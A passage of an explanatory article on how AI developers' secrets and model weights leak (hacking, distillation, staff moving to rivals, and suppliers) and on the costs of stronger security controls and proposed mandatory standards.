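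Stronger controls take time and money. Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features. It has also delayed its next training run by at least six weeks, according to ynet. Mahmood estimates that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. If Chinese developers kept their pace, a six-week delay across the American industry would cut that lead by about a fifth, but a thief who copied the best model's weights could eliminate most of it in a day.

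Companies have reason to avoid these delays unless their rivals accept them too. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, argues that developers "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Lohn also favours mandatory standards, and suggests that companies with at least $500 million in revenue, a threshold from California's AI safety law, can afford them. He says that if Congress does not act, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA may be able to issue directives, as transport officials have done for pipelines and railways.

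The main weakness of these controls is still that they can't protect what people remember. A developer can limit who attends a meeting about a new training method, but excluding too many colleagues would slow the research.

### Other ways that secrets leave

Even perfect employee checks would leave several routes open. The table lists the main ones, with examples from Toner's and Mahmood's testimony and the August risk report.

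| Route | What can leave | Example | Would a staff nationality rule help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Weights, code, internal messages, data | Intruder in OpenAI's internal messaging, 2023 | No, unless an insider helps the hackers |
| Distillation (querying a model at scale) | Answers for training another model | Over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models | No |
| Staff moving to rivals | Methods and research ideas | Frequent, in Toner's account | Only for foreign employers, and it may cause departures |
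| Suppliers | Training data, access to models | Contractors with a key to an unreleased Anthropic model | No, if it covers only the developer's own staff |

Hackers have already taken valuable material. In 2023 an intruder at OpenAI obtained proprietary information about how the company develops its technology. In spring 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. Toner estimates that the weights of a leading model are also several terabytes, so hackers have stolen roughly that much data before. Mahmood points out that insiders can make hacking easier by telling attackers where to look and covering up the evidence afterwards.

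Distillation does not require an insider. Anthropic says three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. In April the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns of this kind, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

Mahmood and Toner disagree about how much distillation matters. Mahmood thinks it may explain why Chinese models stay a steady few months behind, since independent work would be unlikely to produce such a regular gap. Toner replies that distillation mostly supplies training data and can't copy a whole model. She doubts it is the main reason Chinese companies keep up, because their researchers are also innovative. The steady gap is weak evidence for Mahmood's view, because American publications, researchers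 who change jobs and similar access to ideas could also produce it. Lohn says it is unclear whether distillation is illegal, though it breaks the companies' terms of service.

Ordinary job moves are probably the most common way research secrets leave a company. Toner says researchers often carry them in their heads between companies and countries. California generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so an engineer can quit and start at a rival within days. If an American start-up learns a method this way and publishes it, Chinese developers can read it too.

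Suppliers employ people the developer has never interviewed. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. They had access to one of those models, the unreleased Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic says nobody took weights or customer data. A rule about the citizenship of Anthropic's own employees would not have prevented this.

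Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as it closes the easier ways of getting at its models, for instance by verifying customers more strictly and defending against distillation. Security staff would then face more serious attempts at theft, including more attempts to recruit insiders.

Lohn observes that companies are also restructuring their work so that AI agents can do more of it, which means writing down knowledge that used to exist only in the heads of experienced engineers. Companies can restrict access to written records in a way they can't with memory, but a thief can copy those records in minutes. A foreign service would once have had to recruit a whole team of engineers to learn the same things.
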